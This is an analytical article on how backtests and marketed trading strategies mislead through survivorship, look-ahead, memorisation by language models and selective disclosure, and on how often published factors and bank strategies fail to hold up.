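A fund company can create survivorship bias through incubation, in which it starts several funds privately, waits, and then opens some of them to outside investors. Suppose it starts five funds whose managers have no skill, and their yearly returns vary independently around the market's with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of the five will beat the market by about 5.8 points in the first year. The calculation is the same for the best of five worthless backtests, so a real trading record can carry the same bias as a simulated one.

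In *Mutual Fund Incubation*, Evans (2010) found that incubated funds outperformed other funds by 3.5%, adjusted for risk, and attracted more money when they opened to the public. The outperformance then disappeared. Filtering the data by a fund's age or the date it received its ticker symbol removed the bias, but filtering by size did not. Someone judging a fund's record should therefore check when the public could first buy the fund.

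Luck may not explain all of the lost advantage. According to *Star Creation*, a law review article on the practice, some companies give their private funds subsidies that end after the public sale. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found a similar average advantage, of up to 3.41% a year, but many of the funds that companies released had done badly in private. These funds tended to have investment styles that attract large inflows, which suggests that companies considered fees as well as performance.

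### Buying today's winners 20 years ago

Suppose a share index had four members 20 years ago. Company A then grew by 12% a year and B by 7%. C grew by 2% and dropped out of the index, and D went bankrupt. Company E, too small for the index at the time, grew by 18% a year and joined later. The index today consists of A, B and E.

An investor who put equal amounts into the four original members and held on would have earned 6.8% a year. A vendor who downloads today's list and runs the same test on A, B and E will report 14.0%. Leaving out C and D raises the return from 6.8% to 10.0%, which is survivorship bias. Adding E raises it to 14.0%, which is look-ahead bias because nobody could have known 20 years ago that E would qualify. The vendor needs the list of members as it stood on each past date, with prices for the failed companies up to the end.

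*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) compares equal holdings of 56 of today's largest US companies with a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The holdings returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for the fund. They beat the fund by 6.2 percentage points in 2022 and trailed it by 0.7 points in 2026, when the list was roughly current. Equal weighting and which stocks were in favor each year may explain some of these gaps, but choosing the companies with hindsight would produce the same pattern.

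### A headline five minutes too early

Look-ahead can also come from ignoring the time of day. If a company announces its profits at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes, a backtest that matches news to prices by date alone pairs the announcement with the 16:00 price. The simulated trader then buys at a price set before the news came out.

Wang measured how much headline timing matters by testing a simple rule on 2026 data. The rule buys a share after a headline reports good results or a raised forecast, and bets against it after the opposite. It earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when Wang matched them by the minute of publication and traded from the next morning's opening price. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close.

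Wang also built a check for such leaks. It replays an agent's recorded decisions on copies of the market in which random values replace every price and headline after a chosen day. Everything the agent saw up to that day should stay identical, so any change exposes a leak. Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs. The check caught all 48 leaks when the chosen days were the agent's decision days. It missed 12 when it used fixed days, because the agents made decisions only every fifth day and a leak that lasts one evening shows up only on a decision day.

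### What the model already knows

Such a check covers only what goes into the prompt. A language model's training data also contain information about the past, up to a date called its training cutoff. If the vendor's strategy uses a model to choose which shares to buy in March 2020, the training data may include the market's crash that month and its recovery by August, even if every document in the prompt carries an earlier date.

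To test for this, Wang asked models how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving them any data. GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves (1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation). It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. For periods after its cutoff, GPT-5.6 Luna's correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.55.

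The same knowledge can spoil a test of a model's scepticism. Suppose a researcher shows a model the original evidence for 20 published factors, ten of which later failed, and the model rejects exactly those ten. A model trained on the later studies could get this perfect score without using the evidence, and it would be no help with the vendor's unpublished strategy. Training text that mostly praised a factor could also lead a model to accept it when it deserved suspicion. Later returns are therefore a fair check on a model's verdict only if they postdate its training data. Wang's results show that this risk is real, but they don't measure its size in tests of scepticism, because the questions were about share prices.

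### FINSABER: two decades, with the failures left in

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a framework, FINSABER, to test whether the good results claimed for trading agents hold up over more years and more shares. It covers 2004 to 2024 and more than 100 shares. For each test window, it draws on the companies in the S&P 500 at the start of that window, including those that later left the stock exchange. Li and colleagues ran two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, which use a language model to decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. They compared both with buying and holding, and with older trading rules and forecasting methods.

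Li and colleagues first repeated the kind of test in which the agents had done well, trading Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft over six months from October 2022. FinMem's published Sharpe ratio on Tesla was 2.68. In the rerun it was 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with the larger GPT-4o. The runs don't match exactly, because the earlier studies omitted their trading costs and risk-free rate and Li and colleagues had to choose their own. Over the longer period, FinMem's Sharpe ratio on Tesla was almost the same as buy-and-hold's (0.64 against 0.63), and on Netflix it was less than half (0.29 against 0.62).

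The agents did worse in the wider test. On shares picked at random in each window, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned the highest annual return of any method, 14.0% against 9.9% for buying and holding, but its Sharpe ratio was 0.10 against 0.38. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market does not explain.

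It is unclear how much of this decline comes from removing survivorship bias. Most of the agents' apparent advantage had already disappeared in the longer four-share test, which still used four famous winners. An advantage that came from luck in the original six months would also fade over a longer period. Using the historical membership lists then changed both the shares and the method of choosing them at the same time, so FINSABER shows that the early results were fragile but does not measure how much each cause contributed.

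It also leaves the models' memory in place, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that any memory would have helped the agents, which makes the poor results more convincing. That is reasonable because the agents did poorly, but if they had done well, nobody could have told whether skill or memory was responsible. The results also come from models of the GPT-4o generation, which newer models have since overtaken.

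### A benchmark that keeps tomorrow's news out

Wang's November 2026 benchmark, rta-bench-1, tests newer models with tighter control of timing. Six models from four companies traded the 56 large US shares in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rise from January to November 2026. The agents saw each headline only after the minute it was published, and their orders were filled at the next day's opening price, with costs included. They traded each period both with real names and "blind", with the names and dates disguised.

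Wang found no significant alpha in any of 91 agent runs after adjusting for exposure to the market and to three styles of share. Those exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. A single run is a weak test because its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year, so it would need to reach roughly 14 points to be significant. The average alpha across runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes it unlikely that the agents as a group had much skill that the single-run tests missed. Wang also replaced the share in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, where no skill would give the 50th.

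The inputs are free of look-ahead, but the list of shares is not, because Wang acknowledges choosing from today's large companies. This should make the agents look better against an index, so it doesn't explain any shortfall. It matters less when the agents are compared with random choices from the same list.

All six models also have cutoffs after 2022, so only the 2026 period can be free of memory, and three of the models have cutoffs within that period. Memory seems to have helped their trading little. In 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether names were disguised, the agents that saw real names earned 1.3 points more on average, mostly because they held more of the market. GPT-5.6 Luna knew a lot about 2022 when asked directly, but its 20-day forecasts were no better with real names than without. A model may still use memory in one task that it doesn't use in another, and asking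 whether a famous strategy worked is much closer to the direct questions that Luna answered from memory.

### Separating memory from reasoning

The cleanest way to rule out memory of an outcome is to invent the strategy and simulate its returns. The model may still recognise a textbook flaw from its training, but this is less of a problem if the aim is to test whether it can apply what it has read. It is harder to establish whether success on simulated data carries over to real markets, which are messier. Santoni and colleagues could not show that it did for their statistical score.

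Disguising real cases keeps the messiness of real data. Wang's blind runs replaced company names with codes and dates with day numbers, masked well-known people and products, and rescaled every price to start at 100. But the 2020 market is still recognisable because it lost a third of its value in 23 trading days and reached a new high by August, and a famous factor may be just as recognisable from its formula. Xu and colleagues add that disguise can change the task, since it also hides background that an honest analyst would use. If a model scores the same with and without names, it may have ignored its memory both times or recognised the disguised case.

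Testing on events after the training cutoff avoids the need for disguise, but such events are scarce. As with any check against later returns, the researcher needs many strategies or a long wait, and by then a newer model may have been trained on the results. Outsiders usually can't verify the cutoff a developer states, and an agent with web access can look up what happened next. Xu and colleagues also point out that a drop in performance after the cutoff does not prove that the model had relied on memorized outcomes, because the market changed too. Few researchers document even the basic facts, and none of the papers Xu and colleagues reviewed fully reported what its models could have known.

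Some researchers instead train models only on text from before a given date. This removes the later knowledge if the dates on the text are reliable, but the results then apply to a specially built model rather than the one an investor would use. Asking a model what it remembers is easier. A good answer proves that the model has the knowledge, but a poor one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a different question might have drawn it out.

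Researchers could test whether a factor's name affects a model's verdict. They might take a well-known factor that failed, simulate returns in which it works, and describe an honest test with a single trial in two reports that are identical except that one uses the factor's real name and the other an invented one. If the model rejects only the report with the real name, the name has changed its verdict. That isn't always a mistake, since a factor's known failure is a fair reason to start with lower odds. The prompt would have to say that the returns are simulated and ask only whether the test was sound, so that the factor's history had no bearing on the right answer.

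## True evidence chosen to mislead

A vendor with clean data and correct arithmetic can still mislead an investor through selective reporting, which means disclosing favourable results and withholding others, even if every statement is true. Suppose the vendor manages four strategies with real money and advertises only the one that beat the market. An investor who checks the advertised returns against the account statements will find that they match.

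Fabrication is easier to catch in principle because it involves a false statement, such as a claim about a client who doesn't exist or a return that no account earned. An honest summary also leaves things out, but a reader who saw the full record would reach much the same conclusion. If the vendor reports the average of all four strategies, the investor loses detail but isn't misled. Publication bias distorts a whole literature without anyone having to hide anything. If journals prefer positive findings, their readers will see mostly successes even when 20 researchers each write up an honest test in full.

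### Three satisfied clients

Suppose a useful product satisfies 80% of its clients and a useless one satisfies 50%. An investor thinks the vendor's product has a 30% chance of being useful, then reads comments from three clients, all satisfied.

If someone drew the three clients at random, the chance that all three would be satisfied is 51% (0.8³) for a useful product and 12.5% (0.5³) for a useless one. The likelihood ratio is about 4, which raises the investor's odds that the product is useful from 3:7 to about 1.8:1, or a 64% chance.

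Now suppose that the vendor picked the three clients from its 20. It can do so whenever at least three are satisfied, which is practically certain if the product is useful and 99.98% likely if it is useless. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, so the investor should stay at 30%, even though the comments are word for word the same.

Even a small pool of clients gives the vendor a lot of room:

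| Clients the vendor could choose from | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the product is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 64% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 31% |
| 20 | 1.0002 | 30% |

The number of clients matters here for the same reason that the trial count matters for a backtest.

An investor often doesn't know how the vendor chose the clients. Suppose random drawing and picking from 20 seem equally likely, whatever the product's quality. The probability that the product is good is then 37%, much closer to the 30% for picking than to the 64% for random drawing. Picking nearly always produces three satisfied clients, so seeing three raises the probability of picking from 50% to 81%.

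If the brochure only had room for three comments, the investor shouldn't go below 30% either. But if the vendor was free to list every satisfied client, the missing names are also evidence. Among 20 clients, a useful product would satisfy about 16 and a useless one about 10. A list of 16 should raise the investor's belief to 95%, and a list of 10 should lower it to less than 1%.

### Why silence might be bad news

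Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in a paper on warranties from the same year, worked out when such reasoning would force sellers to reveal everything they know. The argument needs four premises:

1. The seller knows the product's quality, and the buyer knows that the seller knows it.
2. The seller can prove the quality at no cost. It can stay silent, but it cannot lie.
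3. Whatever the quality, the seller gains when the buyer thinks more highly of the product.
4. The buyer works out which sellers would choose to stay silent, and sellers expect this.

Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, with each level equally common. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would guess the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by proving their quality. Once they do, the silent sellers range from 1 to 3 and buyers guess 2, which gives sellers with a 3 a reason to do the same. The guess then falls to 1.5, sellers with a 2 prove their quality, and only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling, and by the end of it buyers should assume that a silent seller has a 1.

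On this argument, an investor should assume that a vendor who omits the trial count ran a very large search, so vendors who had searched little would quickly disclose their counts. In practice, however, silence is common, as Zhang's audit of trading papers found. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) gives everyday examples. Most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it, and universities often publicise only the rankings in which they do well.

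One explanation for silence is the cost of proof. Suppose a seller can prove its quality only by paying for an audit, which costs the equivalent of 0.6 points of quality. If buyers expect sellers with a quality of 1 or 2 to stay silent, they guess that a silent seller's quality is 1.5. A seller with a quality of 2 would be left with 1.4 after paying for the audit, so it does better to stay silent. Jin and colleagues also mention that a seller might withhold good news because disclosing it now would make silence harder to explain later.

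The seller may also have no data. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes, in reviewing earlier models, that *unravelling* then fails because the seller cannot prove that it has nothing to show. Suppose half of all sellers never tested their product. Sellers who tested theirs and got a 1 or a 2 can hide among them, and the average quality of the silent sellers is about 2.6. A buyer should therefore lower its estimate of a silent seller's quality from 3 to 2.6, but not to 1. This case fits vendors of trading strategies well, because some keep no log of what they tried, and a vendor with an embarrassing log can say that it kept none.

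A trial count also fails the second premise, because a vendor can state a false count and the investor can't easily check it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a seller in a similar position. The seller runs one experiment publicly, may then run more in private, and chooses which private results to show. The buyer doesn't see the withheld results or the number of extra experiments. Once the classical premises are relaxed, theory doesn't always predict a single outcome. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that the games it studies have stable outcomes with full, partial and no disclosure.

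### Receivers who trust silence too much

Jin and colleagues tested the fourth premise, which is about psychology, on 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, senders earned more for high guesses, and both knew this.

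Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time. They reported a 2 only 44.5% of the time, although under full unravelling they would always report it. Withholding low numbers benefited senders, because receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average when the sender said nothing, while the reporting rates imply that the withheld numbers averaged somewhat under 2. A receiver who followed the theory and always guessed 1 when the sender said nothing would have guessed too low on average, so the right amount of scepticism depended on how senders behaved in practice.

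Receivers who learned the true number after every round had almost stopped guessing too high by the last 15 rounds. It did not help receivers to have also played as senders, to see totals of how often senders had reported each number, or to play for ten times the stakes. Investors in a trading strategy get such feedback slowly, and the vendor may never reveal the rest of the record.

Many people who were naive about the evidence they received were shrewd when choosing what evidence to send. If language models are similar, a model that can write a slanted brochure may still be poor at detecting the slant in one it reads.

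*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) removed the human opponent, so participants didn't have to work out anyone's motives. A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side the participant had chosen. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

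In one task, participants saw 150, then 110, 150 and 110, while two other numbers stayed hidden. For anyone who had guessed "above 100", each hidden number had to be 50, 70 or 90. The best estimate of each was therefore 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six numbers was 110. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. The 74 people in this condition answered 119.4 on average. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each hidden number, and answered 109.8 on average.

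The average of 119.4 combines participants who answered very differently. When Enke classified the participants in this condition and two similar ones by their most common way of answering, 60% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. An on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people had not thought of them. Harder arithmetic increased the neglect. Feedback on six earlier tasks did not reduce it, though Jin and colleagues gave much more feedback, over 45 rounds.

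### When the reader doesn't know the rule

Enke's participants knew how the computer chose what to show them, but an investor rarely knows how a vendor chose its evidence. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) varied what participants knew about the selection, in an experiment close to the client example. Each participant faced an urn in which 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls were red, all equally likely. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and showed every red ball, but showed each blue ball with only a 10% probability. If 40% of the balls in the urn were red, about 87% of the balls shown would be red, and a participant who took them at face value would guess that the urn was 60% red.

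Each version had 62 participants. Those who knew the exact rule chose 60% in 31.3% of their guesses, close to the correct share of one third. Those who knew only that some balls were hidden chose it in 53.1%, hardly better than the 56.6% among those who knew nothing about any selection. Participants in all three versions became more confident as the rounds went on, even in the two versions that didn't disclose the rule, where their samples were becoming almost impossible to draw at random from any of the three urns. The more reflective participants in those two versions were also more likely to overestimate the red balls, because they applied the naive rule more consistently.

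The warning failed here, but the reminder in Enke's experiment helped, possibly because Enke's participants could roughly work out what was missing once they thought about it. People who don't know how the evidence was selected can't make that estimate. If so, telling an investor that this vendor chose three clients from 20 will help more than saying that vendors choose their evidence.

### Language models in the reader's place

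No published experiment appears to have tested a language model as the receiver in a true disclosure game, where the sender can withhold evidence but not falsify it. An experimenter could easily do this by telling a model about the three satisfied clients, changing only the account of how the vendor chose them, and comparing the model's answers with 64%, 30% and 37%. Existing studies cover related abilities.

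One such ability is discounting advice from people who have something to gain. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated a quantity and were then shown another player's answer. Both models moved further towards that answer when they had secretly observed it than when the player had offered it as advice, which is sensible because someone who offers advice may want to mislead.

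Wu and colleagues then wrote short scenarios about finance, property and medicine in which someone recommended a product. The speaker ranged from a stranger to a lover and stood to earn between nothing and $1,000. Wu and colleagues asked each model to rate how trustworthy the speaker was, how attractive the payment was and how good the product was. They used a formula for rational discounting to predict the product rating from the other two. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.79 to 0.91 for four large models that answered directly, and 0.33 to 0.72 for three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

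The correlations for three models fell below 0.2 when Wu and colleagues used real advertising, in the form of transcripts of sponsored segments from 300 YouTube videos with the brand names removed. Adding an instruction to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in every setting, but never above about 0.31. The models also did worse on the longest transcripts than on the shortest, so a long brochure may be harder for them than a short scenario.

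These correlations measure whether a model's ratings move in the right direction, not whether they are low enough. A model that overrated every sponsored product by the same amount would score just as well. Motive is also only a rough guide to missing evidence, because a paid speaker may have shown everything and an unpaid one may have hidden a lot. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

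*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested more recent models by having them bargain over groceries. In some games, one side knew the other's price limit, while the other side had only a range. A separate model rated how readily the uninformed side accepted claims it could not check, on a scale where 0 meant ignoring them, 2 weighing them critically, 3 tending to trust them and 4 trusting them completely. Five models averaged between 2.25 and 2.69. Yet the uninformed side took 58% to 70% of the gains from trade, because it opened with demanding offers based on its range and conceded less. A model can therefore sound trusting without acting on what it was told, so a test of an AI evaluator should record the probability or sum of money it settles on as well as its comments. These bargainers were also free to lie, so their silence did not mean what it does in the disclosure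 argument.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also put models in the receiver's role. The models acted as a court hearing evidence from historical London trials, with the evidence most favourable to the prosecution coming either first or last. Without special instructions, the larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with those that Bayes' rule would give, and the order of the evidence only partly affected them. The court had seen all the evidence by the end, so the study did not test how models respond to omissions.

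*Information Bargaining* (2025) examined games built on a theory in which the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. It first screened five models on 62 settings with known theoretical answers. Only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, came close enough to those answers to be used in the main experiments. The main results therefore describe models picked for agreeing with the theory, and the three models that failed may be a better guide to how an untested model would interpret what a seller reveals.

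A model may neglect contrary evidence even when nobody has withheld it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models judging a claim could return a verdict that favoured neither side, but they sometimes gave a one-sided verdict on evidence they had just listed as pointing both ways. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of 14 models accepted unsupported conclusions from truthful but selected material more than 65% of the time.

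Recent models can also be too suspicious. *Four Bridges* (2026) studies a game in which one agent knows which room is fatal and can warn the others. In 79 runs where the warnings were honest, agents that expressed doubt entered the fatal room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that did not. Doubt was common, and Claude Opus 5 expressed it in 84% of cases. Some of the gap may exist because models that played badly in general doubted more often, but it also appeared within single models. Claude Sonnet 5 entered the room 75% of the time when it was sceptical and 10% when it was not. An evaluator that treats every omission as concealment would make a similar mistake about an honest vendor who tested only one idea and didn't think to say so.

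## How often published and marketed strategies failed to hold up

The more often strategies fail, the more an evaluator should doubt one before reading the evidence. Academics have retested hundreds of published factors, and a few researchers have compared the backtests of strategies that banks sold with the returns after launch. Either set of results could be used to score an AI evaluator's verdicts. The academic results are hard to use this way because researchers who studied much the same factors disagree about how many failed.

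### Two counts of the same literature

An anomaly is a pattern in share returns that standard theories of risk do not explain. To test one, researchers usually rank shares by some characteristic, buy those at one end of the ranking and bet against those at the other. In *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) tested 452 anomalies and found that 65% had a t-statistic below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. With a threshold of 2.78, which adjusts for multiple testing, 82% failed. In a 2017 draft, they had called the literature "infested with widespread p-hacking", but they dropped the phrase from the published abstract.

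Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, reached nearly the opposite result. They rebuilt 161 predictors that had clear evidence in the original papers, using the same years and, as far as possible, the same methods. All but three again had t-statistics above 1.96, and one of those three reached 1.93.

The results differ partly because the teams counted different things. Hou and colleagues got 452 anomalies from 240 characteristics by counting a strategy again when they changed how often it traded. Chen and Zimmermann checked the original papers and found clear evidence of long-short returns for only 118 of the 240 characteristics, and 117 of those reproduced. The 65% therefore includes many strategies that had not been presented as successful in the original papers, so it is not the share of published claims that turned out to be false.

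Reproducing a result on the same data is also a much easier test than confirming it on new data. An investor who reruns the vendor's winning rule on the same five years will get the same Sharpe ratio of 1.5 every time, however many rules the vendor tried. Chen and Zimmermann's success rate is good evidence against coding errors and invented results, but weak evidence against p-hacking.

They do offer one argument against p-hacking. When they sorted shares into ten groups by a predictor, the average return rose from one group to the next in about 80% of steps. They argue that someone looking for a gap between the top and bottom groups would have had to put the eight groups between them in order as well. But luck can also produce that order, because if cheap shares happened to do well for a few decades, the cheapest group would have the highest return, the next cheapest the second highest,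 and so on.

### Very small companies

Hou and colleagues also gave the smallest companies, known as microcaps, little influence. Microcaps make up 60.7% of US shares by number but only 3.2% by value, according to *Pockets of Replicability*, a Systematically Biased blog post on the dispute. If a signal earned 1% a month among microcaps and nothing elsewhere, a portfolio holding every share in equal amounts would earn about 0.6% a month, while one weighting companies by market value would earn about 0.03%.

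Hou and colleagues weighted companies by market value and set their ranking cut-offs using only New York Stock Exchange companies, which tend to be larger, so that microcaps would not dominate the top and bottom groups. When they repeated the test on the original papers' years, 65.4% of the anomalies failed, in a passage that Chen and Zimmermann quote. When they weighted companies equally and set the cut-offs using all the exchanges, 43.1% failed. The treatment of small companies therefore accounts for about 22 points of the failure rate, and the choice of years for almost none of it.

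How to treat microcaps depends on whether the question is if an anomaly is real or if investors can profit from it. A pension fund cannot put much money into microcaps, so an anomaly that exists only there is of little use to it, though the pattern may be real. Chen and Zimmermann say they do not test whether anyone could have profited. They cite Chen and Velikov (2019), which found that the gap between buying and selling prices eliminates most of the return that anomalies earn after publication.

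### From 35% to 82%

*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) starts from Hou and colleagues' 35% replication rate and shows how it changes with each choice of method. It uses 153 factors and counts a factor as replicated if its average return is statistically significant.

| Step | Share of factors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% |
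| Longer sample, 15 more factors, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leave out factors that the original studies found insignificant | 61.3% |
| Test the return after subtracting the part due to market exposure | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard correction for multiple testing | 75.6% |
| Replace that correction with a Bayesian model | 82.4% |

The largest jump, of 21 points, comes from judging a factor by its alpha, the return beyond what its market exposure explains, instead of its raw return. Suppose the market beats Treasury bills by 6% a year. Calm shares, which move half as much as the market, beat bills by 5%, and jumpy shares, which move one and a half times as much, beat them by 6%. Buying the calm shares and betting against the jumpy ones loses 1% a year. Given their market exposure, the calm shares should have beaten bills by 3% and the jumpy ones by 9%, so the portfolio should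 have lost 6%, and its alpha is +5%. Hou and colleagues would count this factor as a failure because they test the raw return, while Jensen and colleagues would count it as a success because they test the alpha. An investor who can hedge market exposure cheaply should care about the alpha, but one who can't may care more about the raw return.

The Bayesian model is the more contested step. It assumes that alphas are zero on average and pulls every estimate towards zero, much as the James–Stein estimator pulls the vendor's best trial towards the average. It also groups the factors into 13 themes, such as value, and uses the record of similar factors as evidence for each one. If 20 measures of cheapness all worked, the estimate for each becomes more certain. In this sample the two effects happened to cancel out.

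Twenty measures of cheapness tested on the same US history may share the same luck, so their agreement may add little evidence. Jensen and colleagues address this with data from 93 countries, which also give a replication rate of 82.4%. Foreign markets partly move with the US market, but they still provide a real test because most of the original researchers had not searched them. Allowing for publication bias lowers the US rate only to 81.5%, or to 79.8% with a more cautious starting assumption. The paper discloses that Kelly and Pedersen are affiliated with AQR, an investment management firm.

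### Overfitting or trading?

A genuine factor can earn less after it is published, because other investors read the paper and compete for the same shares. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tried to separate this effect from overfitting by using the delay before publication. They followed 97 predictors through the original sample period, the gap between the end of that period and publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication.

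The predictors McLean and Pontiff studied earned an average of 0.58% a month in the period covered by the original research. Returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Overfitting should lower returns as soon as the original data end, while most traders learn of a predictor only at publication. Because some traders will have seen drafts earlier, McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that overfitting could explain, and they attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to trading on the published research. Two further findings fit the trading explanation. Returns after publication were lower for predictors that are cheap to trade, and short selling increased in the shares that a predictor ranks as poor.

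Some of the 26% decline would occur even without p-hacking. Suppose true alphas are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3% a month, and a researcher measures one factor's alpha at 0.6% with a standard error of 0.3%. The best estimate of its true alpha is then 0.3%, so its return should fall by half on new data even if the researcher ran only one test. Jensen and colleagues make this point about published factors in general, though they found that returns fell somewhat more than their model predicts.

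Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, give overfitting a larger role. They rebuilt 72 factors, dropped those with an in-sample Sharpe ratio below 0.3, and found that the ratio fell by 43% on average after publication. They then looked for features, visible at publication, that predict the size of the fall:

- The year of publication explained 30% of the variation, with each later year adding about 5 percentage points to the fall.
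- Signs of overfitting explained another 15%. These were the number of operations in the formula, and how far the Sharpe ratio moved when they removed a few shares or observations.
- Measures of how easily investors could trade the factor added almost nothing.

The effect of publication year fits both explanations, since later researchers could search with more computing power and later traders reacted faster. The signs of overfitting are more useful here because an evaluator could look for them in a report. The original t-statistic, which a report is most likely to feature, predicted the fall only weakly.

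Evidence from other countries is consistent with both explanations for why returns fall after publication, that investors trade them away or that luck inflated the original results. Jensen and colleagues cite Jacobs and Müller (2020), who found a reliable decline only in the United States. US shares are cheap to trade, which makes it easier for investors to trade the returns away. But most researchers found their factors in US data, so returns inflated by luck would also shrink only there.

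*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) compared published factors with strategies found by mechanical search. It built 29,000 strategies from 240 accounting variables and kept those with a t-statistic above 2 in the years that the published papers had used. In later years, the mined strategies earned about as much as the published ones, and both groups kept roughly half of their original return. Peer review and economic theory seem to have added little to later returns.

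The same result is evidence that a search can find strategies that work. If nearly all the mined strategies had been worthless, their later returns would have averaged close to zero. Good strategies must be much more common among those built from accounting ratios than the one in 100 assumed earlier for vendors' strategies, so an evaluator's starting odds should depend on where a strategy comes from.

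### Bank strategies before and after launch

Marketed strategies have held up worse than published ones. Investment banks sell "alternative beta" products, which follow fixed rules to earn returns from factors rather than from the market as a whole. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied 215 of them in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016) and found a median fall of 73% in the Sharpe ratio between the backtest and live trading. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives the median ratios as 1.20 before launch and 0.31 after. The fall was over 30 percentage points larger for complex strategies than for simple ones, as one would expect from overfitting.

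The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). Over 10.7 years, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.31. If a strategy's true ratio were 0.31, a bank would have to pick the best of about 300 independent versions to reach 1.20 by luck alone. An optimiser can easily run that many versions, but few would be independent. The live period, from 2005 to 2015, included a financial crisis, so overfitting probably wasn't the only cause of the decline.

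In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) examined a much larger set of 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data. With every strategy rescaled to 10% volatility, the average return fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after, equivalent to Sharpe ratios of 0.41 and 0.10. The data exclude strategies that institutions considered but never launched, and the returns leave out trading costs.

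Liu's main explanation is that institutions tend to launch a type of strategy when that type has been doing well, and the good spell then ends. Returns fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points after launch for the two-fifths of strategies launched after the strongest spells for their type, but rose by about 0.8 points for the fifth launched after the weakest. A strategy's returns can therefore fall after launch even if nobody tuned it to past data.

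Liu goes further and argues that the backtest contains almost no information about the individual strategy. An extra percentage point of return before launch was associated with an extra 0.14 points after launch, but only 0.03 points relative to similar strategies. These figures are not directly comparable because the 0.14 comes from returns rescaled to 10% volatility and the 0.03 from unscaled returns, so low-volatility strategies could account for some of the drop. Liu also reports that controlling for the benchmark's return left the 0.14 almost unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with common conditions explaining most of that relationship.

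A further test found that institutions did not launch strategies at peaks in the strategies' recent performance. This rules out one kind of cherry-picking but not overfitting, because tuning a strategy to its full history improves the whole backtest, not just the last few months.

An AI evaluator should check the paper's closing rule for discounting backtests before using it. Liu multiplies the return before launch by 0.137, then subtracts 5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which the strategy's type has been beating its long-run average. In the paper's example, a 12% backtest at 1.5 standard deviations becomes an expected loss of 5.9%. Liu chose 5 points to match the gap between strategies launched after the weakest spells and those launched after the strongest. But if the spells follow a bell curve, those two groups lie about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so a gap of about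 5 points implies a deduction of about 2 points per standard deviation. The expected loss in the example would then be closer to 1%.

### Algorithms, indexes and the marketing rule

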